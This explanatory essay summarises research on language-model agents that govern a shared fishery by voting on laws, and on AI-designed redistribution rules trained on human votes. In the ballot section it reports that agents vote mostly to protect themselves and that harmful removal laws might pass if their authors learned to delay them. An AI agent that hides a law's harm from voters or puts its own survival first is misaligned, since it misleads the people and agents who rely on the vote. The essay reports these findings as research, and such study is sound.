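The voting groups had no way to enforce their penalties. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave language-model agents the power to do so. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round. An agent that catches too few uses its savings, and drops out for good if they run out. The number of remaining fish doubles each round, up to the lake's capacity.

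A lake with a capacity of 100 can supply 50 fish a round indefinitely, and five agents need only 35. In a harder version, the capacity gradually falls until the lake can supply only 32.5 fish a round, so the agents have to save early. In the harshest version, the supply falls to 28 fish a round, which is enough for only four agents.

After each catch, the agents discuss what to do and can propose laws, written as short computer programs. Software tests each law on a copy of the game and shows voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves the law, it runs automatically every round. Laws can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or remove a member.

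Rehm ran eight models five times each in every version. A run succeeded if the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Agents that the group had deliberately removed didn't count as starving.

| Fish the lake can finally supply each round | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government seemed to help when fish were plentiful. The improvement had a p-value of .035, but this rose to .211 after Rehm corrected for running six tests, so chance remains a plausible explanation. When fish were scarce, laws made almost no difference to this measure.

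### Voting on who must leave

The agents in the harshest version knew how to reduce the demand for fish. They often proposed removing members but rarely approved these proposals. Across all three versions, 17% of proposals would have removed an agent named in the preview, and only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches.

Many of these removal laws were also harsher than necessary. Removing one agent would have been enough if the lake was full, but in the harshest version, 91 of the 118 laws that named victims would have removed at least two. Only one of the 91 passed. The agents facing removal voted in favour 6% of the time, and those that would have stayed did so only 18% of the time.

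Rehm tried three changes to the harshest version:

| Version | Success | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | One run succeeded, after removing four agents |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 15.0% | Every removal law passed |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 27.5% | All 11 successful groups removed members |
| Majority vote with a reserve of 100 units | 27.5% | 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members |

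The dictator could pass laws without a vote but passed slightly fewer per run than the ordinary majority did. The improvement wasn't statistically significant, and the experiment can't separate the effect of giving one agent power from the effect of passing fewer laws.

The reserve made most removals unnecessary. If the agents kept the lake full, they would be at most 7 fish short each round, so 100 units could cover the shortfall for the whole game. But 29 of the 40 groups still failed. They had to both preserve the fish stock and pass laws to distribute the reserve.

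### What the ballot shows

The wording and timing of a removal law greatly affected how models voted on it. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and asked models to vote on different versions of it in identical situations. When the law removed an agent immediately and the preview named that agent, 8% of votes were in favour. When the same removal would happen only in a later crisis, the preview showed no effects and 55% of votes were in favour.

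Misunderstanding the law doesn't fully explain how people voted. Two thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal when they explained their vote. When Rehm showed voters the full program instead, 80% mentioned it. Approval fell for both versions but was still 35% for delayed removal, compared with 4% for the other.

Naming the future victim lowered approval of the delayed law to 33%. Most of the drop came from voters protecting themselves, since approval fell by 39 percentage points when the named agent was the voter and by 5.5 when it was another agent.

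A single added sentence could also change the result. In a separate test under the harshest conditions, agents approved their own removal 34% of the time. A reminder of their duty to the community raised this to 91%, while an instruction to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%.

A designer who lets agents write the laws therefore still strongly influences which ones pass, by choosing the prompt and what the ballot shows. The harmful removals could also pass more easily if the agents that wrote them learned to delay them. Rehm's voting test used only one law for this comparison, so the size of the effect may differ for other laws.

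### A redistribution rule trained on human votes

An outside search can also look for rules that people prefer, instead of rules that maximise a score the designer has chosen. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tested this in a four-player public goods game. Each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 each. The players' pooled contributions grew by 60%, and a rule set each player's share.

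Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the three poor players have 2 coins each and contribute both. The pool of 11 coins grows to 17.6. The researchers considered three standard ways to divide it:

| Division of the pool | Rich player ends with | Each poor player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed ("libertarian") | 13.0 | 3.2 |
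| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed ("liberal egalitarian") | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule is best for the poor players here, but the rich player would have kept 10 coins by contributing nothing. If that player stops contributing, the poor players lose most of the benefit.

Koster and colleagues looked for a more popular rule in four steps:

1. They recorded how people played under various rules.
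2. They trained neural networks to imitate the players' contributions. The simulated players tended to vote for the rule that paid them more relative to the coins they started with.
3. They used reinforcement learning to train another network to divide the pool in a way that won as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule.
4. They tested the trained rule on new people and used the results to improve the simulation.

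The trained rule also took account of how much each player could afford to contribute. Unlike the liberal egalitarian rule, it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. In the tests, people played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

| Alternative | Votes for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
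| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | 57.2% |
| Human referees paid for each vote they won | 62.4% |

Participants had no reason to vote strategically, because the chance of playing a rule again equalled its share of the group's votes. This is the random dictator method applied to two options.

Training a rule to win votes didn't ensure that it beat the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality. In the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues report that the trained rule won 64.5% of the votes when all players had 10 coins, but only 43.5% when one had 10 and the others had 2.

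The method needs initial rules for people to experience, and the designer's choice of these could affect the result. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that starts with random rules and alternates between collecting votes and training a better rule. After about seven rounds, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

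But participants who know that their behaviour will train the rule may try to influence it. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that neither the training process nor the finished rule is guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour. Learning a rule from votes therefore doesn't prevent misreporting, even when people vote honestly in the final comparison.

### Maximising welfare instead of votes

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team trained a planner to maximise the total that players kept. Four people drew on a pool of 200 units. Each round, the planner decided how much to give each person, and each person chose how much to return. The returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200.

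When everyone was paid equally, people usually returned too little and the pool ran out. Paying people in proportion to what they had last returned kept 60% of the pools going for all 40 rounds, but in each of those pools, at least one of the four players had stopped receiving money. Anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, and so had nothing to return after that.

The trained planner also stopped paying people who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer so they could contribute again. Players earned about 150% more in total than under proportional payments, and their earnings were more equal. In about 36% of games, all four players were still active at the end.

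The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the planner. It combines equal and proportional payments, with this weight on the equal part:

weight = (pool ÷ 200)²²

When the pool is full, everyone gets the same payment. The weight on equal payments is about 0.32 at 190 units and only about 0.10 at 180. The rule therefore rewards contributors while the pool is recovering, then brings the others back once the pool holds enough for them to contribute usefully.

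The preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) compares this simple rule with a planner retrained on more human data. The planner produced a higher total, but the simple rule led to a more equal division. Players found the rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. Part of its advantage may have come from the instructions, which explained how it worked.

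So people didn't want the rule with the highest total welfare. A designer who had measured only earnings would have chosen the planner.

Work on common pools has since moved to larger networks. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner for players who share several overlapping local pools, then turns what the planner learned into readable rules based on the available resources and each player's number of connections. The planner is trained in a simulated evolutionary game, whereas Koster and colleagues trained theirs on imitations of human players. Tests with people would still be needed to show whether they behave as the simulation assumes and accept the rules.

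### Protecting those who lose the vote

A rule that wins most votes can still treat a minority badly, as when the majority controlled the averaged preferences. In the redistribution game, the rich player was a minority of one but had some protection because the others needed that player's coins.

The rule trained on simulated selfish players paid mostly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. When real people played under it, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less than under the rule trained on human behaviour. A minority with nothing the majority needs couldn't protect itself by withholding contributions. For example, when three players divide a dollar by majority vote, two can split it between themselves, and the third has nothing to withhold.

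The training objective also gave the minority a little influence. It added up all four players' chances of voting for the rule, so raising the rich player's chance counted as much as raising a poor player's by the same amount. But a rule that was very bad for one player could still have scored higher if it gained enough extra support from the other three.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective. A designer could instead set a hard limit, just as a rule can require a minimum number of approvals. If every player had to receive at least 25 cents of the dollar, two players could still outvote the third, but they could take no more than 75 cents between them.

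Such a limit protects a minority only if the majority can't vote to remove it. In Rehm's fishery, the software rejected any law that set catch limits low enough to force agents into poverty, however many agents supported it. But it allowed laws that exiled members, so whether an agent could stay depended entirely on how the others voted.
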